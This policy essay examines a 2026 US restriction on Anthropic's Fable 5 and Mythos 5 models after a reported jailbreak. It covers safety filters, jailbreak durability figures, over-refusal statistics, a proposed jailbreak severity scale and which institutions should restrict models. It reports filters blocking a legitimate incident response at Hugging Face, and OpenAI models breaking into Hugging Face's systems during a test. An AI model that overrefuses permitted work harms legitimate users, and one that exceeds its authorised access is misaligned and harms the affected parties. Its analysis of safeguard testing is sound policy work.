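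Another order might also affect mainly foreign customers. Mondaq reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy since the June order to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can use this information to tell foreign customers from Americans, the government could impose a future ban without cutting off Americans, and it would face fewer complaints at home.

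Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to Astra before its release, so any such ban must allow exceptions. Neither company has said whether it needed US permission to work with UK AISI.

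## Whether a safety filter should count for or against restriction

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 even though the model had Anthropic's strictest filter yet. An official deciding whether to restrict a similar model could count its filter as a reason against restriction, treat the need for the filter as a sign that the model is dangerous, or give credit only for protection that outsiders have confirmed. The US government has not published a rule on which approach it takes.

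### The case for the developer

The argument for giving credit starts from what people can do with the product on sale.

1. A government should restrict a product only for the harm that people can still do with it.
2. A working filter removes most of the harm that people could do with the underlying model.
3. A government should therefore be more lenient towards a model with a working filter than towards the same model without one.

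The best reply is that officials cannot see whether a filter is working. They have to estimate the remaining harm from tests, many of which the developer designed or paid for. A test measures only how well particular testers did in the time they had, and a foreign intelligence service has more time.

Supporters of the developer also worry that restriction would discourage caution. Anthropic said that other public models found the flaws described in Amazon's report without anyone bypassing a safeguard. Fable 5's wide safety margin blocked some of that work, so getting Fable 5 to do it counted as a jailbreak, while GPT-5.5 could do it on request and nobody called that a failure. A developer with stricter filters than its competitors will therefore have more jailbreaks to explain. If officials also cite its warnings against it, the next developer has a reason to filter less and publish fewer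 warnings.

There is little sign of that so far. In September, three months after the June order, OpenAI gave Astra a Critical cyber rating and published test results that made the model look dangerous. OpenAI was on better terms with the government, so it had less to lose by being candid. But the order seems at least as likely to push developers towards blocking too much.

Anthropic argued in its statement of 12 June that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would halt new releases by every leading developer. AI Village, a group that organises public events for attacking AI models, agreed, although it has spent years demonstrating how weak model safeguards are. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) accepts that determined attackers can get past safeguards and that their long-term protection is limited. It considers this a limitation of the technology, which means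 that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance.

Officials can answer that they never needed to apply the standard to everyone, and that requiring strong but imperfect filters on a few models would not halt the industry. One official told Axios that only models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and the department eventually accepted a filter that blocked one technique in over 99% of cases.

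The developer's other main argument is that competing models are available. The R Street Institute asked why the government had placed no similar controls on GPT-5.5 if the technique was a threat to national security. A month before the order, security writer Bruce Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that found flaws equally well with more guidance from the user.

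Banning a model with strong safeguards protects nobody if attackers can switch to a less guarded model that is equally good at the tasks that matter. But in UK AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5, and the retests of Amazon's report covered only easy flaws.

### The open letter

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the best-known protest against the June order. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* asked Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross to lift the controls on both models. It had 76 signatures on the morning of 15 June, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and 126 when SC Media counted them. At least 26 of the 126 were current or former heads of information security. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency.

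The letter focused on what defenders would lose. AI has made it much easier to find flaws and write exploits, so defenders need it to fix new code and decades of old code before an adversary attacks. The signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good", and said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They concluded that taking the best tools from defenders without a good reason was dangerous.

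Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". The clearest tension is between its two main claims, that other models can do the same work and that defenders lose a lot without Fable 5. Defenders would lose a lot only if Fable 5 had abilities that the others lack, and an attacker who got past the filter would gain those abilities too. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down hacking abilities that they had previously described as a threat.

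In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable 5 could not search the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for security flaws, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He said only Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. On this view, Fable 5 helps a programmer check a piece of code but withholds the steps an attacker most wants.

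That answer applies to Fable 5 as long as its filter works on the larger tasks, but it does not apply to Mythos 5, which the letter also called for restoring. The case for restoring Mythos 5 depends on who had access to it, and Korman noted that most defenders would still have been unable to use it after the controls ended.

### The case against the developer

The opposite argument has four premises and concludes that officials should treat a strict filter as a warning and restrict the model until they have their own reasons to trust its protections.

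| Premise | Strongest reply |
|---|---|
| A developer annoys its customers with a strict filter only if it thinks the model is dangerous | CAISI can test the model without the filter, so officials don't have to guess |
| A filter can fail all at once if someone publishes a universal jailbreak | A developer that hosts the model can repair the filter or switch the model off |
| The developer judges whether its own filter has failed | Outside testers can check, if they have enough access |
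| Some harms are permanent, such as the theft of secrets | This supports a quick, short restriction, but a longer one needs evidence |

A strict filter should not count as evidence against a model, because a developer could then improve its position by releasing the same model without the filter. An official may reasonably ask for tests because a model has a filter, but once CAISI has tested the unfiltered model, the official learns little more from the filter about what the model can do.

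The third premise has better support. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the method was not a true jailbreak, which would have to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The spokesperson said the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it declined, and that the separate filters were still running.

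The distinction is sensible because the filters are meant to catch what the model's training misses. But Anthropic wrote the definition and then applied it to its own product, and a company in that position could fail to convince an official even if it were right every time.

CAISI would be the obvious body to check such claims. But the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. If they did, they made exceptions, because UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's filters is still known only through Anthropic.

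### How long filters hold against experts

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, says that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The jailbreaks produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so a filter that fails in this way loses nearly all of its protection. Fable 5 held up better, at least at first. UK AISI and others tested it before launch, and on 30 June 2026 Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

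The time that testers need to break a filter has varied widely.

| System | Kind of misuse | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model tested by UK AISI | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Another leading model, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, tested by UK AISI in 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| Fable 5, in a bug bounty run before launch | Cyber and other misuse | None found in more than 1,000 hours |

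The rows are not fully comparable. UK AISI's times are for skilled specialists working on a particular system, while Anthropic's bounty hours add up the work of many people. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its own staff, but once one person finds a universal jailbreak, everyone else can copy it.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports similar differences within single systems. Biological misuse took about five hours to unlock, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and Davies attributes the improvements to engineering effort.

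That finding affects both arguments, because an official cannot assume that a more capable model has better or worse protection. Since effort improves filters, a government that rewarded good filters would probably get better ones.

American testers have also broken strong filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the two institutes found universal jailbreaks in the company's safeguards, and that the company used the findings to improve them. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If others can build similar tools, the hours a person needs to break a filter will become a poor measure of its strength.

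In its test of GPT-5.5, UK AISI used a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times to address the weakness, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked.

OpenAI argues in its system card for GPT-5.6 that narrow jailbreaks are less of a concern because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needs a new trick for each exchange soon gets stuck. For example, if a trick works nine times out of ten and the attack takes 50 steps, the chance of getting through all of them without a block is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

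The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot retry and uses the same model for every step. A careful attacker could do the routine steps with an open model and save the jailbreak for the one step that needs a better model. Narrow jailbreaks are less dangerous than universal ones, but how much less depends on what other tools the attacker has.

### What filters cost in blocked work

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, during a test that went wrong. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to help analyse the records of the attack. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) says the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It says the safeguards could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker".

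The team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the job in hours rather than the usual days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) does not name the American model, but DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the team had tried Claude Opus and Fable.

If so, the filter failed by Anthropic's own standard, because Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to study it as benign uses that Fable 5's filters are not meant to block. The incident also illustrates the developers' argument about alternatives. Because of the safeguards, Hugging Face moved the work to a model it could run without any outside filter, and an attacker can make the same switch.

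Few developers publish figures for this kind of error. OpenAI's system card gives some for biology, but they cover only the models' own responses, not the separate filters.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology requests handled without needless refusal | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |
| Severe requests handled safely | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |

Between GPT-5.4 and Sol, needless refusals fell from about 30% to about 1%, while unsafe answers to the most severe requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. OpenAI relies on its filters to catch many of those unsafe answers. Judging by these figures, a developer can remove most false alarms with a modest loss of safety, at least in biology, where harmless and dangerous requests are easier to tell apart than in cybersecurity.

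In cybersecurity, developers have had more success by checking who the user is. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI offers to vetted users. OpenAI assessed this version at the same High level as Sol, below Critical. Vetting reduces refusals for people who can complete it in advance, but a company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night may not have time to apply.

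### Credit for what outsiders have tested

The test results support a position between the other two. A developer's word is not enough, because experts have broken filters that developers considered strong. But filters differ enormously, so treating them all as worthless would be wasteful. New jailbreaks will also keep appearing, so how quickly a developer repairs a filter matters as much as how strong it was at launch. A filter should count in the developer's favour only to the extent that outsiders have tested it and the developer repairs it quickly.

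TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, made a similar point in Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*. He expects people to get past any model's protections and thinks the important question is whether a defender or an attacker finds the weakness first.

Serious outside testing requires the developer to give testers extensive access. OpenAI says it gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring systems. UK AISI could also switch off individual safeguards to test the others separately. An ordinary attacker has none of this, so a jailbreak that took UK AISI seven hours might take an outsider much longer. If testers with this much help fail to break a filter, that is stronger evidence that the filter works than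 an ordinary bug bounty can provide.

The strongest objection is that the position depends on institutions that may not be available. Few organisations can run such tests, and a small developer cannot make CAISI or UK AISI test its model. A government that wanted to block a product could leave it untested. Each update to a filter also makes the last test result less reliable, as happened with GPT-5.5.

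Rewarding fast repairs also has a drawback. The quickest way to fix a gap in a filter is often to block a broad range of related requests. Anthropic's June repair stopped nearly all uses of Amazon's technique but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. Testers should therefore report how much harmless work a filter blocks as well as how long it withstands attack. With that addition, this is the most defensible of the three positions. It still doesn't settle whether an official should restrict a model, because even a leaky filter does little harm if the model behind it has no special capabilities.

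### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. All the figures in it are invented, and only the way they interact is meant to be realistic. For one month of a ban:

harm prevented = attackers × chance of bypass × uplift × loss per attack

Here, uplift is the chance that an attacker who gets past the filter will carry out a serious attack that other tools would not have made possible. The government should compare the result with the damage that defenders would have prevented by using the model that month.

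| Invented figures for one month | Anthropic's account | Officials' account | Officials' account, better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who try | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of bypass | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Uplift | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Loss per extra attack | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Harm prevented by a ban | $1 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Defensive benefit lost | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
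| Better choice | Leave on sale | Ban | Leave on sale |

The first two columns differ only in the uplift. Anthropic said the bypass gave attackers nothing that weaker models lacked. If so, the uplift is close to zero, and the ban does $20 million of damage to prevent $1 million. Officials said the bypass opened the full abilities of Mythos 5. If so, the ban prevents five times as much harm as it causes. The ban prevents more harm than it causes when the uplift is above 2%.

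The third column shows how a filter can justify leniency even if the officials are right about the model. Reducing the chance of a bypass from 10% to 1% makes the ban a bad choice again. The chance of a bypass is the figure that outside testers can help estimate.

The defensive benefit is also uncertain, because defenders can switch models just as attackers can. If GPT-5.5 is nearly as useful to defenders, a ban costs much less than $20 million. On Anthropic's account, a ban would make sense only if it cost less than $1 million.

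Averages also don't show whether a filter could fail for every attacker at once. A 10% chance of bypass could mean that each attacker separately has one chance in ten, or that there is a 10% chance each month that someone publishes a universal jailbreak and all 200 attackers get in. The expected harm is $100 million either way, but in the second case, nine months out of ten are harmless and the tenth causes $1 billion in harm. A government responsible for power stations and banks may reasonably worry more about the second case.

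The developer can reduce that risk by acting quickly. If attacks are spread evenly over a 30-day month and the developer shuts the model off after three days, the bad month costs $100 million. The developer can do this only when access to the model is hosted.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi proposes an experiment to measure the uplift. It would use real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who did not know where the flaw was would attack the software through Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, and others would try with the weaker models. Zvi expects no uplift, but the experiment could prove him wrong. It would need a secure laboratory and the software owner's cooperation.

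### How much time a ban can buy

A ban on one model helps only until attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general ability. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

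On the officials' invented figures, a ban gains $80 million a month after subtracting the loss to defenders. The ban would prevent nothing once an open model of the same ability appeared, because attackers could use that model with no filter. The total gain would be $320 million if the open model appeared after four months and $560 million if it appeared after seven. If a competitor already sold an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the ban would gain nothing even in its first month.

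Fable 5 was released on 9 June. Given how far open models lag in cyber capability, a comparable one would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. It could take longer, because the lag is an average and Mythos Preview was already well ahead of the previous trend. The joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI in July found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models in hacking.

A delay of several months could help a lot if defenders used it well. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August, described a "limited window" for repairing weaknesses that had accumulated over years. But repairs are slow, as Project Glasswing's first weeks showed.

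The best use of the window would be to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers while giving defenders the strongest available models. But for two weeks, the June order took Mythos 5 away from the American companies that were using it to find flaws. A restriction that exempted vetted defenders would have wasted less of the time it gained.

### The proposed severity scale

Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, to help developers and officials agree on how serious a particular jailbreak is. The software industry already has a common scale for rating ordinary flaws, but none exists for jailbreaks. The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes.

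| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (uplift) | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do as much | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many targets and attack types |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
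| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring ends at level 0.

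Under this rule, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, Anthropic's example of uplift, would have been rated more serious in December 2021 but is rated level 0 today, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

The rating of Amazon's finding could vary across most of the scale, depending on whose account a reviewer accepted. By Anthropic's account, the finding provided no capability gain, which puts it at level 0. If officials were right that it gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, it would score high on both capability gain and breadth. Its discoverability also rose within days, when news reports described the general idea. The two sides could have used the scale to identify where they disagreed, but not to settle the disagreement.

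#### The authors' interest in the scores

Several of the companies drafting the scale sell AI models, and a low score gives a government less reason to restrict their products. The rule about zero uplift is the easiest to abuse, because a developer that chooses generous comparison tools can end the scoring before anyone considers the other axes. The rule against lowering a score offers little protection if the first score is zero.

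The interests of those drafting the scale differ. Amazon, whose report led to the shutdown of Fable 5, is helping to draft it. Companies that buy security tools from each other also want honest ratings. But no developer should score jailbreaks of its own model without a check. CAISI or UK AISI could choose and run the comparison tools, and the developer could publish any objections.

The draft is also vague about how anyone must respond to a score. Anthropic promises to begin temporary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak at the most severe level, such as one that criminals are already using against power grids. It has set no deadlines for lower levels, so an official could not use the draft to judge whether those jailbreaks were fixed quickly enough.

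#### A falling score in a more dangerous world

The scale measures each jailbreak against whatever else is available, so its ratings fall as other AI models get better at attacking software, even though defenders may not have caught up. Log4Shell does not show this problem, because scanners can find the flaw and a fix has existed for years.

Suppose five companies release equally capable models, one after another, and someone jailbreaks each of them. If a jailbreak is scored by what it adds to the capabilities already available elsewhere, the first scores high because no other model can do what it unlocks, and the fifth scores zero because four others already can. Each of the later companies could correctly say that its own jailbreak added almost nothing. But attackers can now use any of the five models, and fixing one leaves the other four available.

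Weak filters make the problem worse. If even one developer's model helps attackers on request, its abilities become part of the comparison, and jailbreaks of all the better-guarded models look less serious.

Despite this objection, the scale is still useful for deciding about a single model. If attackers can easily use the other four, banning the fifth will not make anyone much safer, and a score of zero correctly reflects that. But the scale would mislead an official deciding whether models of that kind had become too dangerous as a group. That official would need a second score that compared every jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. In the example, all five jailbreaks would then score the same, and the official could consider a rule for all five companies at once.

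## Which institutions should decide

Deciding whether to restrict a model involves several tasks, and no existing institution is good at all of them. The most sensible division would have public technical institutes test models, including how long their safety filters hold against experts, while security agencies handle the secret intelligence. A separate body would have the power to order restrictions, and it would have to publish its standards and defend its orders in court. The United States has the institutes and the agencies, but it has no such body.

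### Four tasks in one decision

- Measuring capability means finding out what the model can do without its filters, and how much that adds to existing tools.
- Testing safeguards means finding out how hard it is to get past the filters, and how much harmless work they block.
- Judging the threat means deciding whether someone dangerous is trying to get the model or already has it. Much of the evidence is secret.
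- Ordering a limit means weighing the likely harm against the cost to everyone who would lose access, and then binding the company to the result.

Testers need technical skill and access to the unfiltered model. Intelligence analysts need security clearances. The official who signs the order can rely on other people's expertise, but must have legal authority and answer for mistakes.

In June, Amazon, the NSA, CAISI and the Commerce Department each reportedly did part of this work. The government has published none of its work, so critics of the order cannot tell which step went wrong. The step matters because a new test could correct a mistake about the model's abilities but not one about Chinese spies.

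The table gives rough judgements of the candidate institutions, based mostly on how they behaved in 2026. The entry for a regulator describes one that a new law could create.

| Candidate | Knows the models | Can see secrets | Speed | Independent of the developer | Independent of politics | Open to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best | Rarely | Hours | No | Mostly | No |
| BIS, acting by letter | Relies on others | Yes | Hours | Yes | No | Barely |
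| CAISI | Well | Some | Days to weeks | Mostly | Partly | Issues no orders |
| UK AISI | Well | Some British ones | Days to weeks | Mostly | Of American politics | Issues no orders |
| White House and security agencies | Well, on hacking | Yes | Hours | Yes | No | Barely |
| Regulator set up by statute | Would have to hire experts | If the law allows | Days, with emergency powers | If well funded | Partly | Yes |
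| Private auditors | Varies | Rarely | Weeks | Only if the developer does not choose them | Mostly | Issue no orders |
| Courts | Poorly | In private hearings | Weeks to months | Yes | Mostly | Yes, to higher courts |

### Who should test

A developer knows its model best and can repair a filter overnight. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April without a government order. But developers also make money from releasing models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) accepts part of this criticism, writing in its June framework for regulation that "self-assessment is not enough".

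CAISI and UK AISI are the best candidates for measuring capability and testing filters, because they already do both and have no commercial interest in the results. Their main weakness is that they are not independent. Developers give them access voluntarily, the June order cut off UK AISI's access in the middle of a test, and CAISI is part of the department that issued the order.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of that plan, Khan (2026) writes that the government has classified intelligence and secure computers but still lacks access to the models, up-to-date testing methods and experts like those the developers employ.

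OpenAI would have CAISI develop its tests with the companies. This would save time but also give the companies influence over the tests they have to pass. Khan notes that federal agencies normally have to invite public comment and give reasons when they change binding rules, and that the blueprint leaves this process out.

A shortage of skilled testers could also lead to broader restrictions. An agency can judge a model's capability by testing that model alone, but to judge uplift it has to know what every other available model can do. Hoefer argues that the capability test is much easier to run and that agencies will therefore gradually adopt it, whether or not it is the better policy. A government that wants to restrict only models with real uplift has to pay for enough testers to measure it.

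Private auditors could add to that capacity, and politicians would find them harder to pressure. But a developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate auditors and assign them at random, and that the industry pay them from a common fund. Khan doubts that the country needs a new auditing industry when there are only about five frontier developers, and thinks that government testers might be faster and more independent. Auditors also tend to check whether a company follows its own safety rules, which helps little if the rules are weak.

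California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent AI auditing on 9 September, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. Neither law gives auditors access to classified evidence, because a state cannot grant federal security clearances.

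### Who should judge the threat

Only the security agencies can judge whether a foreign intelligence service is targeting a model. A developer may notice a suspicious account, but it cannot see intercepted messages or reports from spies. The agencies can also act within hours.

Their main failing is that outsiders cannot check their work, which is also difficult to share inside the government. Khan writes that there are no usable arrangements yet for bringing classified intelligence into model testing, and that sharing the intelligence may be harder than gathering it.

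An agency should therefore answer a narrow question in writing, such as whether a Chinese group has obtained access to Mythos 5 and how. Whether to withdraw the model from everyone else is a separate question, and having secret information does not make the agency better at weighing the harm to hospitals and software companies.

The best case for letting the White House decide is that it can weigh those costs, and voters can hold a president responsible for the choice. But a president has friends and enemies in the industry, and some companies can reach senior officials much more easily than others. Amazon's chief executive could mention the flaw in Fable 5's filter during a call he already had scheduled with the White House, but a small company could not have raised its concerns so easily.

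### Who should order a limit

The best argument for a BIS letter is speed. The Commerce Department can use an existing law and can lift the order without waiting for anyone else's approval.

The main weakness of the letter is that a company cannot know in advance what will trigger a letter and has few ways to challenge it afterwards. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies (section 4821 of title 50), so a company has to rely on narrower claims, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

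The R Street Institute objects to any use of export controls on hosted software. It argues that these controls work for physical goods because officials can track serial numbers, inspect warehouses and visit the buyer. With a hosted model, officials have only user accounts to check. A foreigner can hide their location with a virtual private network, and an American can pass the model's answers to someone abroad.

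This is a good argument against sorting customers by nationality. It is weaker against government limits in general, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint for a hosted model, and shutting the model off there worked. R Street's warning about precedent is more persuasive. Any later administration can now use such a letter against a developer it dislikes, without showing that anyone was harmed. R Street wants durable and predictable rules but does not say which institution should run them.

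Judges are independent of both the developer and the president, and American courts already read classified evidence in private in some national security cases. But judges know little about testing models, and courts are slow. When Anthropic challenged its exclusion by the Pentagon, it waited more than five months for a final judgment from one court and more than six months for one from the other. Courts are therefore better suited to reviewing someone else's order under a short deadline than to making the first decision.

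A regulator set up by statute could apply a standard Congress had chosen before anyone knew which company would break it. Rozenshtein argues that Congress will have to provide such standards and a defined process if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off. The main drawback is that this regulator doesn't exist, and Congress could take years to create it. The companies it regulated would also know more than its staff. The president would probably choose its head, so a statute could reduce political influence but not remove it.

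### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block AI models. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

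Anthropic's accompanying framework gives more detail. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. As one option, an agency could act only after one of four failures:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
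- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the model as deployed, "even taking active safeguards into account".

The last condition would make a working filter count in the developer's favour. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limit access to a model already on sale. The agency might have to ask a court for these measures. In an emergency it could act first, but the limit would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

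These safeguards would have prevented much of what critics disliked about the June order. But under this option the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. If the NSA learned that Chinese spies were using a model, and the private evaluator had no clearance to see the evidence, perhaps none of the four conditions would apply. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself, which would help close this gap.

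The proposal also serves Anthropic's interests in some ways. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its lead. The size thresholds partly answer this concern because they exempt small competitors. They also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

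OpenAI's June blueprint would require CAISI to test a model before release but would not let CAISI block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. Without enough staff, CAISI could not delay a dangerous model, though a licensing agency with the same shortage might delay every model, including harmless ones.

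On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that the rules should depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier. He wants governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but does not say which institution could order a company to stop.

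NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes OpenAI's call for regulation as a reversal for a company that had resisted it, and cites critics close to the White House who think such rules would protect the largest developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* adds that a large laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. That criticism is weaker if the rules cover only a few companies. But a law that required only what those companies already do would change little beyond preventing them from stopping.

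*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) went beyond the question of release, proposing evaluators inside the companies and speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control. A regulator with those powers would need to see a model while the developer was still building it, so its independence from both the company and the White House would be even more important.

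### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The bills most relevant to restricting models would give the decision to quite different institutions.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Main power | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under rules written by the Commerce Department | Review before release, with recommendations the developer must generally follow | Introduced 10 November, sent to two House committees |
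| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Introduced 23 July, in a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Mainly outside auditors and federal rules on disclosure | Risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Revision outlined 19 November, without new text |
| Senate draft | Federal government | Block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |

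The American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring a licence. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and that the developer could release it if the government missed the deadline. The bill's sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to do these reviews.

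He is right about clearances, but his bill would make one intelligence agency, the NSA, responsible for measuring the model, judging the threat and recommending what the developer must do. The NSA is skilled at hacking and used to secrecy. A developer that disagreed with its recommendations would need a strong right of appeal, or it would face much the same problem Anthropic faced in June.

A developer that defied an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, but the Act would probably not have covered Fable 5. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old and had probably not earned that much. The bill also excludes incidents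 that occur during structured testing, which seems to describe what Amazon's researchers were doing.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the Senate draft would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill that month (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

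Disagreement over state laws could delay all of this. Khan warns that Congress might override state rules before CAISI has working tests, leaving a period with neither. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures in its framework. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding substantive obligations on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Its co-author Lori Trahan now proposes keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal minimum.

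The politics may change in January, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Republican Senator Ted Cruz said he hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*), but the parties' leaders had not agreed on a bill, and Democrats were still arguing about which committee should write one. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

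### The European Union's power over models

The European Union already has statutory power to take a model off its market. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes large-scale danger to public health, safety and public security. It presumes a model is capable enough to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

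The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying, if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the independent scientific panel that advises it. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

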